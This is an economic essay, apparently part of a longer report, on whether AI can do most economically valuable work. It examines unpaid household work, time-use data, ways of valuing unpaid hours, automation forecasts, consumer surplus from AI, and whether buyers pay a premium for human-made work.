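In *Economics of Household Production* (1934), the American economist Margaret Reid proposed what is now called the third-person test. An activity is productive if you could pay somebody else to do it and still get the benefit. Cooking dinner and bathing a child pass because you could hire someone to do them, while eating, sleeping and watching a film fail. Motive doesn't matter, so weeding counts as work even for someone who loves gardening.

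The test suits questions about AI because it separates tasks from the people who do them. If nobody else could do something for you, it makes little sense to ask whether a machine would do it better.

In 2013 the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets the standards for employment surveys, adopted a similar definition. It defines work as any activity that produces goods or services for other people or for one's own use. Employment, which is work done for pay or profit, is only one form of work. Other forms include volunteering and producing goods or services for one's own household. A father who leaves his job to look after his baby is therefore still working, though he is no longer employed.

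### Why GDP leaves it out

The System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for calculating GDP, uses a different boundary. According to CISSTAT's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, the 2008 edition counts as production all goods that households make for themselves, the housing that owner-occupiers provide for themselves, and the work of paid domestic staff. It excludes the other services that members of a household provide for each other. GDP therefore includes the tomatoes a family grows for itself but not the work of making them into soup. The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out a century ago that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper, even if she continues to do the same work.

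The 2008 edition gave three reasons for the exclusion. First, household services have little connection with markets. Second, they have no sale price, so any value would be a rough estimate. Third, adding such large estimates would make the accounts less useful for managing inflation and unemployment. If housework counted as employment, almost no adult would be unemployed.

Feminist economists, including Marilyn Waring in *If Women Counted* (1988), reply that the exclusion distorts policy and hides work that women mostly do. Homes are not isolated from markets. If a hospital sends patients home early, relatives take over the nursing, but the accounts show only the hospital's saving. Statisticians already estimate rent for people who own their homes, so the lack of a price doesn't rule out an estimate. The objection about unemployment has also been weaker since 2013, because the newer definition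 lets statisticians count housework as work without calling it employment.

Statisticians have a reasonable case for leaving housework out of GDP, which central banks use to set interest rates. That reason doesn't apply to a measure of AI's share of work, which nobody uses to manage inflation, but unpaid work would still be difficult to value.

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts keeps the boundary of GDP but gives unpaid household services more attention. Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) list these services among the topics of a new chapter on well-being, outside the main sequence of accounts. A United Nations draft encourages statisticians to draw "complementary accounting boundaries" that include such work. The revision also proposes a standard breakdown into childcare, adult care, nutrition, transport, household management, housework and shopping, and suggests tables that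 show household and market production side by side.

### Diaries and the problem of doing two things at once

Statisticians measure unpaid work by asking people to account for a whole day. For the American Time Use Survey, interviewers telephone one person per household and ask what they did the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and for how long. About 6,100 people took part in 2025. Averages over thousands of people and all days of the week are fairly reliable, even though one day reveals little about any individual.

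The main difficulty is that people often do two things at once, especially when looking after someone. The survey counts only the main activity. If people can't say which one it was, the interviewer records the first they mentioned. If a mother cooks while her toddler plays nearby, the survey records her time as cooking. Making breakfast for her son also counts as a household activity, not as childcare.

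The survey makes one exception, for children under 13. Interviewers ask when a child was in the person's care during other activities. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), adults in homes with a child under 13 averaged 5.1 hours a day of this secondary childcare in 2025. They spent 1.9 of those hours on leisure and 1.2 on household activities.

Adding all 5.1 hours to the total would count the 1.2 hours of housework twice, but omitting all 5.1 would treat an evening when a parent can't leave the house as free time. The 5.1 hours also exclude being on call at night, because the count stops when the last child goes to bed. The survey has no similar measure for other kinds of care, such as staying within earshot of a parent with dementia.

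Whether AI can do on-call care is also hard to score. A sensor can detect that a child is awake or that an old man has fallen, but the adult in the next room is there to respond.

### How many hours

These are the survey's averages for Americans aged 15 and over in 2025, including students and retired people:

| Hours a day | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities, such as cooking and cleaning | 1.58 | 2.38 | 1.99 |
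| Shopping and using services | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Caring for members of the household | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Caring for and helping people in other households | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Volunteering | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **Total unpaid** | **2.80** | **4.04** | **3.44** |
| Paid work, commuting and job searches | 3.82 | 2.84 | 3.32 |

Unpaid work takes slightly more time than paid work, and women do about three fifths of it. The categories don't match Reid's test exactly, because "using services" includes sitting in a barber's chair, which nobody can do for you, and nobody can commute for you either. The government shutdown stopped the interviews, so there are no diaries for 30 September to 11 November. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can't measure the effect of this gap, but time use has historically varied little with the seasons.

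Volunteering adds about seven minutes a day to the average. On any given day 5.3% of people volunteer, for a little over two hours each. The volunteering row covers only work done through an organisation, so driving a neighbour to hospital as a favour goes in the row above. Under the 2013 labour standard, unpaid help for other households also counts as volunteering. Even with that help included, volunteering is only about 8% of unpaid work, so including or excluding it hardly changes the total.

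In Britain, people aged 15 to 64 spend about 43% of their working and studying time on unpaid domestic work. The gap between women's and men's unpaid work varies a lot between countries. In Turkey, women spent 4 hours 3 minutes a day on household and family care in 2025 and men 58 minutes, according to Anadolu Agency's *Geçen yıl gün içinde en fazla zaman 8 saat 55 dakikayla uykuya* (2026). Romanian women spent 4 hours 17 minutes, nearly twice as long as men, according to Antena 3's *INS*.

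The ILO estimated in 2018 that people worldwide did 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and housework a day, and that women did about three quarters of it. If today's 3.6 billion workers average 40 hours a week, they do about 20.6 billion hours of paid work a day. Unpaid work would then be about 44% of all hours worked, though the two figures come from different years.

### Putting a wage on an unpaid hour

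Suppose an accountant who earns $60 an hour spends an hour making dinner. If a housekeeper charges $15 an hour and a cook charges $20, there are three ways to value that hour:

- The generalist replacement cost is $15, what a housekeeper would charge to do this and any other chore.
- The specialist replacement cost is $20, the pay of someone who does this particular task for a living.
- The forgone wage is $60, what the accountant could have earned instead.

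The forgone wage measures what the cook gives up, which matters to someone deciding whether to hire help. But it gives strange results as a measure of the work itself. The same dinner is worth four times as much when an accountant cooks it as when a shop assistant on $15 an hour does. The method gives no obvious value for a retired person's cooking, and if employers underpay women, it also undervalues what women do at home. It also assumes that the accountant could have worked another paid hour that evening, which many employees can't do.

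Replacement cost fits the Charter's phrase better because it prices the task instead of the person. The specialist version accounts for skill, so an hour of nursing a sick parent counts for more than an hour of dusting. But specialists are usually faster. If a professional cleaner can do in one hour what takes a householder two, multiplying the householder's two hours by the cleaner's wage gives twice what the job would have cost. A generalist wage can cause the same error, but paid housekeepers probably work at closer to a householder's pace.

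*Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) estimates the value of unpaid household work in the United States. It treats each household as a firm that sells services to itself without making a profit, so the value of those services equals the cost of labour plus the cost of using cars, appliances and other durable goods. The labour cost is divided among services according to the time they take, so an hour of childcare is valued at the same wage as an hour of laundry.

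| Household service | Value added in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cooking | $1,370 billion |
| Housework | $1,046 billion |
| Household management, including gardening | $989 billion |
| Transport | $932 billion |
| Childcare | $667 billion |
| Shopping | $489 billion |
| Care of adults | $155 billion |
| **Total** | **$5,648 billion** |

Childcare makes up a surprisingly small 12% of the total. This is partly because the estimate counts only main activities, which leaves out secondary care, and partly because it values an hour of childcare no more highly than an hour of cleaning.

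Household production makes up 16% of GDP when GDP is extended to include it, down from 18% in 2003. Bridgman attributes the decline to faster growth in services that were already mostly in the market, such as health care, rather than to families paying for services they used to provide themselves. The share fell much more between 1965 and 2003, so the weight of unpaid work, like other weights, depends on the base year.

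Total wages are a better comparison than GDP for estimating unpaid work's share of all work, because GDP includes income from capital. American employees earned about $15 trillion in 2024, so the $5.6 trillion of household production would be about 27% of the combined total. That is a little too high, because the $5.6 trillion includes the value of using cars and washing machines. Unpaid work takes up about half of all American working time but accounts for only about a quarter of the value of all work, because statisticians price it at a low wage.

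### Could AI do the housework?

The main forecast comes from *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), for which Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts to estimate how much of the time people spend on each of 17 household tasks could be automated in five and ten years. According to the University of Oxford's *Not doing housework*, 29 of the experts were from the UK and 36 from Japan. The experts first answered alone, then saw a summary of the group's answers, with reasons from those who had given the highest and lowest estimates. After seeing the summary, 57 experts changed at least some of their estimates.

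On average, they expected 27% of the time to be automatable in five years and 39% in ten. The ten-year figure was 44% for housework and 28% for care. It was highest for grocery shopping, at 59%, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21%.

The 39% is a plain average of the 17 tasks and ignores how long people spend on each. Weighting by time seems to make little difference here. In the American survey, caring for and helping other people takes up about a fifth of the time spent on household work, excluding volunteering. Weighting the averages for care and housework by these shares gives about 41%.

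The experts disagreed far more than that. The most pessimistic expected an average of 9% over ten years and the most optimistic 72%. Experts in the UK averaged 42%, compared with 36% in Japan. Men were more optimistic than women in the UK but less optimistic than women in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men in such jobs do so little housework that they see little demand for machines to do it. That is plausible, but the sample was small and not random, and age differences could also explain some of the pattern.

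Lehdonvirta and colleagues told the experts to consider only what was technically possible, but most of the explanations for low scores on care were about other things, such as privacy, the child's development and whether parents would accept a machine. The 28% therefore probably understates what the experts thought machines could do. However, saving time is a weaker test than the Charter's.

A companion study, *The future of unpaid work* (Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023), used a different method and reached a higher figure. It matched 19 household activities with similar paid occupations and took those occupations' automation scores from three earlier studies, including Frey and Osborne's. It then applied the scores to time-use diaries from adults aged 20 to 59 in the UK and Japan. With all three sets of scores, automation could save 50% to 60% of the time spent on unpaid work. On an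 average weekday, that would free about 3.5 hours for a Japanese woman, 3 for a British woman, 1.5 for a British man and 1 for a Japanese man.

The three sets of scores agree on the total but not on the tasks:

| Activity | Frey and Osborne | Japanese study | English study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 80% | 46% | 62% |
| Cleaning | 66% | 100% | 68% |
| Most childcare | 8% | 0.3% | 56% |
| Care of an adult | 52% | 6% | 54% |

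High scores for some activities offset low scores for others, so the similar totals are weak evidence that any of them is right. All three sets also derive from Frey and Osborne's method or original ratings, so they aren't independent.

The first two columns are probabilities that a whole occupation will become automatable, which Hertog and colleagues treat as shares of time. An 80% chance that machines will be able to do a cook's entire job becomes an 80% saving in cooking time. The two can average out to the same thing over many tasks, but they mean different things for a single task. Some tasks are also matched only loosely to occupations, such as shopping, which gets the score for cleaners and maids. And a restaurant can justify buying a machine that a family of four can't, so Hertog and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be at the high end.

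Both studies are old for forecasts about AI. Frey and Osborne's ratings date from 2013, and the experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The experts' five-year forecasts came due between September 2025 and June 2026. Time-use surveys can't show whether the 27% was right, because it refers to what machines could do, not what households have bought.

### Robots in the home

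People bought 18.6 million household robots in 2019, about 50 times the number of industrial robots sold that year, but most were vacuum cleaners and mops. Cleaning floors is only part of indoor housework, which, including laundry, takes Americans 0.56 hours a day, or about a sixth of their unpaid work.

To cook, fold clothes or bathe a child, a machine must handle objects in cluttered rooms that differ from home to home. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga don't expect robots to do such work at commercial scale before 2029. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores. 1X planned to have employees remotely control the robot for chores it hadn't learned, so people would still be doing that work.

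AI without a body can help with paperwork, planning and shopping. Americans spend 0.17 hours a day on household management, which includes filling in forms and organising a party, and 0.30 hours buying goods. Together these make up about 14% of unpaid work, but some shopping still means going to a shop, so a tenth is a reasonable guess for the share that AI could do without a body. Reaching the experts' 39% would also require capable robots.

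### Adding 3,000 hours to the example

Suppose people in the example economy do 3,000 hours of unpaid work a week in addition to the 4,000 paid hours. Unpaid work is then 43% of the total, the same proportion as in Britain. If AI can do 39% of the unpaid work, that adds 1,170 hours to the 1,750 paid hours it can do. AI can then do 2,920 of the 7,000 total hours, or 41.7%, compared with 43.75% of paid hours alone.

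At $15 an hour, the unpaid work is worth $45,000, which raises the total from $130,000 to $175,000. The AI can do $68,150 of the paid work and $17,550 of the unpaid work, so including unpaid work lowers its share by value from 52.4% to 49.0%, just below one half.

The table shows how the result changes with the wage and with what AI can do. The $32.50 represents the forgone wage because it is the average wage in the example. The last column uses the middle of the range from Hertog and colleagues.

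| Weight for unpaid work | AI can do 10% of it | AI can do 39% of it | AI can do 55% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, paid and unpaid alike | 29.3% | 41.7% | 48.6% |
| $15 an hour (generalist) | 41.5% | 49.0% | 53.1% |
| $20 an hour (specialist) | 39.0% | 48.2% | 53.2% |
| $32.50 an hour (forgone wage) | 34.2% | 46.7% | 53.5% |

Within each column, AI passes one half either at all three wages or at none of them, so how much unpaid work AI can do matters more than the wage. With unpaid work valued at $15 an hour, AI would need to be able to do 43% of it to reach half of the total value. That is just below the experts' ten-year forecast for housework but far above their forecast for care.

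Valuing unpaid work at a higher wage lowers AI's share in the first two columns. It raises the share slightly in the last column, the only one where AI can do a larger fraction of the unpaid work than of the paid work.

Counting on-call care could change AI's share more than any of these wages. Suppose parents in the example are also responsible for children during 2,000 hours of leisure a week, and AI can't take over that responsibility. If AI does 39% of the other unpaid work, counting those hours in full would reduce its share of all hours from 41.7% to 32.4%. Babysitters are paid for such hours even when they spend them watching television, though few people would pay a parent a full wage for doing the same.

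### In the total or beside it?

The case for including unpaid work is that payment doesn't change what the work is. If everyone in the example paid a neighbour $15 an hour to do their housework, and did the neighbour's in return, the wage bill would rise to $175,000. AI's share would fall from 52.4% to 49.0%, so an AI system that had qualified as AGI would no longer qualify. That would be odd, because people and machines would be doing the same work as before.

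Leaving out unpaid work excludes a larger share of women's work than of men's. In the American survey, unpaid work makes up 59% of women's working time and 42% of men's. A claim that AI outperforms humans at most work should not depend on excluding most of the work women do.

One argument for excluding unpaid work is that many readers will take "economically" to mean that somebody pays for the work. A wage also shows that a buyer thought the hour was worth its cost, while no buyer checks whether someone who spends all Saturday on their own lawn needed the whole day. Parents may also want to look after their own children, even if others could do it. And the value of unpaid work depends on which wage the analyst picks, so it is a poor basis for a contract.

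These are good reasons to be cautious about the number, but they don't show that the work has no economic value. Families pay for childcare, cleaning and cooked meals when they don't provide them themselves. The Charter's phrase refers to valuable work, whether or not it is paid, so Reid's test is a better guide than a payroll to what belongs in the total.

In practice, the best approach is to publish the paid figure with an extended figure beside it, as statisticians already do for GDP. The extended figure should be published with the wage used, the treatment of on-call care and the share of household tasks AI can do, because each can change the answer. In the example with 39%, the paid figure is 52.4% and the extended figure is 49.0%. Someone with those results could say that AI can do most paid work, but not that it can do most economically valuable work.

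## Market prices or consumer welfare

"Economically valuable" could refer to what buyers pay for work or to how much better off the work makes people. The two can differ, since housework can be valuable without having a price, and paid work can be worth much more or less than its price. Apart from counts of workers and hours, the calculations so far have used what buyers pay.

### Water and diamonds

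In 1776 Adam Smith observed that water is extremely useful but buys hardly anything, while a diamond has little use but buys a great deal. Economists later explained this by separating the total value of a good from its marginal value, which is the value of one more unit. A household would pay almost anything for the first few litres of water it needs each day to survive, but it may use the last few to rinse the car. Every litre costs the same, so the price reflects the least important use. Diamonds are scarce enough that even the buyer of the last one sold will pay a lot for it.

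Consumer surplus is what buyers would have paid for something minus what they did pay. If you would pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes and the shop charges $70, your surplus is $30.

Suppose the demand for some service, such as bookkeeping, follows this line:

price = 60 − 0.3 × hours bought

Buyers would pay almost $60 for the first hour, $30 for the hundredth and nothing for the two-hundredth. The surplus is the triangle between this line and the price, or half the hours bought times the gap between $60 and the price. If people do the work for $30 an hour and AI then does it for $3, the results are:

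| Price per hour | Hours bought | Spending | Consumer surplus | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 100 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| $3 | 190 | $570 | $5,415 | $5,985 |

Spending falls by 81%, but the surplus is 3.6 times as large. Buyers gain $2,700 by paying less for the hours they already bought and $1,215 from the extra 90 hours. But the bookkeepers lose their $3,000. If they can't find other work and get nothing from their free time, the net gain to society is only $915.

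Now add a second service with the same demand, which only people can do and which still costs $30 an hour. The automated service starts with half of the total by any measure:

| Weight | Automated service's share at $30 | Share at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 50% | 16% |
| Total benefit | 50% | 57% |
| Consumer surplus | 50% | 78% |

Total benefit is a better measure of what the work is worth than consumer surplus, which also depends on how the price divides the benefit between buyer and seller. If a monopolist sold excellent bookkeeping and charged every buyer the most they would pay, consumer surplus would be zero.

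Fixing the weights at the old prices would keep the automated service's share of spending at 50%, but it wouldn't correct for differences between price and benefit that existed before AI. In the example economy, AI's share would stay at 52.4% if the total benefit of each group's work were 1.5 times its pay. If shop and care work were instead worth three times its pay, AI's share would fall to 49.4%.

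### Paying people to give up Facebook

Auction bids give some evidence of what buyers would have paid. *How much is social media worth?* cites an estimate that eBay's buyers gained $7 billion of surplus in 2003, with a median of $4 per purchase. Free products are harder to value because their price never changes, so market data can't show how demand responds to price.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, avoided this problem by offering people money to stop using a product. Each person chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a certain sum. The sum varied from $1 to $1,000, so the answers together traced out a demand curve. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the researchers carried out the choice of one in every 200, picked at random, and paid only after checking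 that the person had stayed off Facebook. The median American user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, although the margins of error are too wide to show that the value fell.

They also ran cheaper surveys, with 64,940 responses, about losing a whole category of products for a year. Nobody received any money. The median values in 2017 were:

| Category | Payment wanted for a year without it |
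|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is a proposal to publish such values alongside GDP. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, pooled the two years of the Facebook experiment, with 2,885 participants, and found a median value of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. Across 202 million American users, that adds $102 billion to GDP in 2017.

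They estimate that including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to annual growth from 2003 to 2017. The higher figure depends on the price at which nobody would use Facebook. They estimated that price without the lowest and highest offers. Including those two offers raises the estimated welfare gain over the period from $231 billion to $1,013 billion.

The argument for GDP-B is easier to defend than its exact numbers. Suppose people used to buy a $200 camera and a $100 phone, and now buy a $100 phone that takes equally good pictures. Each person spends $200 less and gains $200 of surplus, so GDP falls as people become better off. A free chatbot that replaces a paid translator has the same effect.

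### The surplus from generative AI

In August 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they compare this with American revenue of about $7 billion for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Collis's slides in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* calculate the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month over 12 months.

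Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, have since reported two newer surveys. They asked users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for one of seven sums between $1 and $500:

| Survey | Respondents | Average value a month | Median value a month | US users | Surplus a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1,491 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
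| March 2026 | 1,908 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |

The latest estimate, from July 2026, is $183 billion. According to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, the average value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase came from new users.

The original $97 billion is the least well supported of these figures. Collis's slides attribute the $98 to a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024, but the 2026 paper gives that value for July 2025. The only earlier survey it mentions, from December 2024, had 502 respondents and a median of $0.52.

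A small group of users accounts for much of the total. In March 2026, 12% turned down even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. The true total could be higher, since some might have wanted far more than $500. But if every user valued the tools at the median, the surplus would be about $16 billion a year.

These estimates also differ from the value of work done by AI because they include the value of chatting for fun. They can overlap with GDP too, since almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs. If a freelancer wants $500 to give up the tools because she would lose clients without them, part of that $500 is income that GDP already includes.

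### Why the answers don't add up

The usual criticism of such surveys is that people answer carelessly when no money is at stake. For Facebook, this seems to have made the values too low. Collis reports that people wanted 3.5 times as much when the payments were real. In 2017 the median for Facebook alone was about $453 a year with real payments, while the hypothetical median for all social media was $322. Part of that gap may exist because the first figure covers only Facebook users.

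The question also determines which substitutes are available. Someone who loses only ChatGPT can switch to Gemini, but someone who loses every AI tool can't. In the Facebook experiment, people who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less money to give up Facebook.

Consumer welfare is hard to add up across separate products because the value of one product can depend on which others people have. Suppose two apps are identical and having at least one is worth $50 a month. A user who loses one app loses no value, but a user who loses both loses $50 a month. Adding the values of the two apps measured separately gives zero. For complements, adding overstates the total. If a phone is useless without its charger, losing either one removes the full value of the pair, so adding the two losses counts that value twice.

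For *Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement*, Coyle and Nguyen (2023) ran three large British surveys before and during the Covid lockdowns. The answers gave a clear ranking of products and often changed in plausible ways when people had to stay at home. But Coyle and Nguyen warn against using such answers to estimate total welfare, partly because respondents have no budget. Someone can ask for $17,530 to give up search engines and $8,414 to give up email without having to pay either sum. The eight American medians add up to $32,252, more than half of American GDP per person in 2017.

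Using total benefit as the denominator for all work would make this problem much worse. No payment would persuade most people to go without food for a year, so farming could outweigh all other work combined. AI's share would then depend almost entirely on its share of farm work. An analyst could avoid this by asking about a small loss, such as 1% less of each kind of work. But the benefit people lose from a small reduction is close to what they would have paid for the lost work, so the weights would again be close to those based on market prices.

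### Harm, public services and rivalry

A buyer's willingness to pay leaves out effects on everyone else. If a company pays $50 for an hour of work that does $20 of damage to its neighbours, the work is worth only $30 to society. Nguyen points out that harm can raise GDP, since people spend money on repairs after accidents and on cleaning up pollution.

Subtracting harm from the weights can make some of them negative, and AI's share can then fall below 0% or above 100%. Suppose one kind of work is worth $100 and another does $20 more harm than good. If AI can do all of the first and none of the second, its share is 100 ÷ 80, or 125%. Giving a weight of zero to work that does more harm than good avoids this.

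State schools don't charge for lessons, so national accounts usually value them, like other free public services, by what they cost to provide, which is mostly wages. If a government doubled teachers' pay, the recorded value of teaching at current prices would nearly double even if pupils learned no more. If AI did the marking for a tenth of the cost, the recorded value of marking would fall by 90% even if pupils got the same marks. Parents never have to decide whether the lessons are worth their cost, so the cost is weaker evidence of benefit than a market price.

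Some work mainly moves income from one rival to another. If two companies are fighting over $1 million, each may be willing to pay lawyers $200,000 to improve its chances, but whatever one wins the other loses. Cheap AI lawyers might let both sides prepare ten times as many arguments and leave their chances unchanged. Each company's demand curve for legal work would then imply a large surplus that the two together never receive. Lawsuits also deter people from breaking contracts, and advertising that takes customers from a competitor may give them useful information, so it would be wrong to give such work no value, but there is no agreed way to separate the useful part.

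### Whose dollars count

Prices also give more influence to people with more money. A rich family might pay $100 for an hour of tutoring while a poor family could pay only $10, even if the lesson helped both children equally. Surveys that ask how much people would pay have the same bias.

Distributional weights correct for this by counting a dollar of benefit more if it goes to someone poorer:

weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^η

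The parameter η (eta) sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If η is 0, every dollar counts equally. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone on half the average income as for someone on the average income. Suppose the average income is $60,000 and the two families earn $200,000 and $20,000. With η at 1, their weights are 0.3 and 3, so both lessons have a weighted value of $30.

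Suppose that in the example economy, the work of analysts and managers benefits people with twice the average income, shop and care work benefits people with half the average income, and all other work benefits people with the average income. AI's share of the wage bill then falls from 52.4% to 43.4% if η is 1, and to 34.2% if η is 2. The share would rise instead if AI were better at the work that poorer people rely on.

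Data on how people behave can inform the choice of η, for example by showing how much they will pay to avoid a risk to their income. But deciding how much one person's gain should count against another's is an ethical judgement. Setting η to 0 is also a choice, though easy to overlook because the formula then gives the same result as ordinary addition.

### Prices or welfare in the Charter's phrase

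Welfare is closer than market price to the ordinary meaning of "valuable". If AI cured a common disease for a few cents per patient, the work would still be very valuable despite its low price. OpenAI's mission also refers to benefiting humanity, not to sales.

The case for prices is that official statistics already record them, and an AI company would find it hard to skew those statistics in its favour. It could influence a welfare estimate much more easily by choosing how to word the survey, where to cap the offers or what value to use for η. No one has estimated the total benefit of every occupation's work, so no one can yet calculate a welfare-weighted share of all work.

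For the Charter's phrase, market prices from before AI made the work cheap are the better weights. They avoid the absurdity of the cheap cure because the work keeps the weight it had when people did it. They still omit side effects and the needs of poorer buyers, so anyone using them should check how large those omissions would have to be to change the answer. The earlier check for errors in wages works here too. AI's share falls to one half if shop and care work deserves 78% more weight than its pay gives it. With distributional weights and an η of 1, income differences alone could justify that increase if the people who rely on shop and care work earn a little over half as much as everyone else.

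## Work valued because a person does it

Market prices from before AI include whatever buyers paid to have a person do the work. For most work that amount is probably zero, since few people care whether a person or a machine sorted their post. But people at a concert pay partly to watch a person play, and they wouldn't get that from a machine that played equally well.

Work is human-valued if the buyer would get less from an equally skilled machine. There are four kinds:

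| Why a person matters | Examples | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The person is the product | Sport, live music, theatre | Audiences lose interest in human performers |
| The relationship matters | Care from a parent or friend, long-term therapy | People form bonds with machines that mean as much to them |
| Law or accountability requires a person | A judge's ruling, an engineer's signature | A new law |
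| Buyers simply prefer a person | Handmade pottery, table service | Tastes change |

Motorbikes are faster than any sprinter, but they haven't replaced sprinters in athletics because spectators want to see what a human body can do.

When a relationship matters, even another person may not be an adequate substitute. A hospital visit to your friend wouldn't mean the same if a stranger went in your place, so by Reid's third-person test the visit isn't work at all. Substitution is easier in paid relationships. A patient can change therapists, but has to start again with someone who doesn't know them.

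A judge's ruling has force because the judge has legal authority and has to answer for misusing it. A legislature could give software the same authority, and AI's share of work would then rise without any change in its abilities. Tasks that need a person by definition take up only 0.1% of American labour time in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's data, while other legal restrictions block AI from another 8.0%.

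One job can involve several of these kinds. A therapist has a licence and a relationship with each client, and some clients would dislike talking to software. Most such jobs also include ordinary work, such as a concert violinist booking hotels.

### What "outperform" means for a concert

Saying that a machine outperforms a person assumes that both supply the same thing. They supply different things if having a person do the work is part of the service. A flawless robot pianist could count as a success because it played the notes better, or as a failure because the audience wanted a person. It could also fall outside the comparison.

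Treating human origin as part of a service is risky because whenever AI learned to do a job, people could claim that customers had been paying for a person to do it. One way to test such a claim is to offer buyers a machine's work of equal quality, tell them a machine did it, and see whether they pay less.

AI can supply part of the value of a service even when clients prefer a person. Suppose clients pay $60 for an hour of advice from a person and would pay $45 for equally good advice they knew came from AI. AI can then supply three quarters of the value, and the other $15 is a human premium.

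### How the share can move either way

In the example economy, AI can do the work behind $68,150 of the $130,000 weekly wage bill, or 52.4%. Shop and care workers earn $13,500 of the total, including $10,800 for work that AI can't do. Suppose that $10,000 of that $10,800 pays for care that families want a person to provide. If an analyst excludes that care from the total, AI's share rises to $68,150 ÷ $120,000, or 56.8%.

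AI may also be good at work that buyers want a person to do. Suppose $5,000 of the managers' and professionals' work that AI could do is advice that clients want to hear from a person. If this $5,000 stays in total pay but no longer counts as work AI can do, AI's share falls to $63,150 ÷ $130,000, or 48.6%.

Only $3,150 of such work, 2.4% of the wage bill, would bring AI's share down to one half. AI's share falls less if clients would pay something for its advice. With $5,000 of such advice, AI's share stays above one half as long as clients would accept the AI version at a discount of less than 63%.

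### What people say and what they pay

In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for AI-generated work, but they didn't have to pay anything when they answered.

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same painting lower for beauty, profundity and worth when it was labeled as AI-made. Other researchers found similar effects for music and news headlines.

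The effect seems to disappear when people have to pay. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a short story, then labelled it as either human-written or AI-generated. The 654 participants rated the story and stated how much they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. The AI label lowered the ratings, but they found no difference in reading time or in what participants would pay or do.

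In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for more than 1,600 computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. Some participants, including professional game developers and graphic designers, improved simple games by instructing an AI coding agent. An AI designed other games without human help. Buyers tried the games and said how much they would pay to play each one instead of the original.

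In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Telling them who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than human-designed games when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a change small enough to be chance. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer didn't matter either. Buyers had noticed the information, since they later remembered correctly who had designed 92.8% of the games.

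Both experiments are evidence against a general human premium, but neither involved an in-person service, where a premium seems most likely. In the games market, AI wrote the code for the "human" games too, and buyers played a stranger's game for only about a minute, so the result is weak evidence of what parents would pay for a human childminder.

Rarity can add to the value of human work. *What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Bids for human-made art were 44% higher when there was one copy instead of many, but bids for AI-generated art were only 21% higher. Imas thinks this is because people assume that AI art can always be reproduced. The 44% is a premium for exclusivity, which an artist who sells unlimited prints wouldn't get. It doesn't measure how much more people pay for human-made art than for AI art.

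### Jobs that people don't want AI to take

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about which jobs they would let AI take over. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and for less money. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations in the first case to 58% in the second.

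Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is. But resistance fell from 70% of occupations to 42%, a drop of only two fifths. Some of the remaining resistance may come from doubt that AI could ever be good enough. Allwork.Space (2026) reports that strong moral opposition applied to about 12% of occupations, and that roughly 94% of people supported using AI to assist workers.

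Clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86 on a 1-to-7 scale of moral objection to AI taking their jobs, while search marketing strategists scored 2.31, according to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers' Jobs*. Scores for single occupations are rough because the survey collected only about 25 ratings for each (23,570 in total, according to the abstract quoted in the 2026 blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*).

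The 12% is a share of occupations, not of pay, so it can't be subtracted from a wage bill.

The survey also measures what the public would allow, which can differ from what buyers value. People objected to AI fraud examiners even if AI could do the job, but a bank that hires a fraud examiner presumably just wants to find the fraud. These objections could lead to a law requiring a human examiner. Without such a law, the bank has little reason to pay extra for a person.

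### Rating whether a task loses its value

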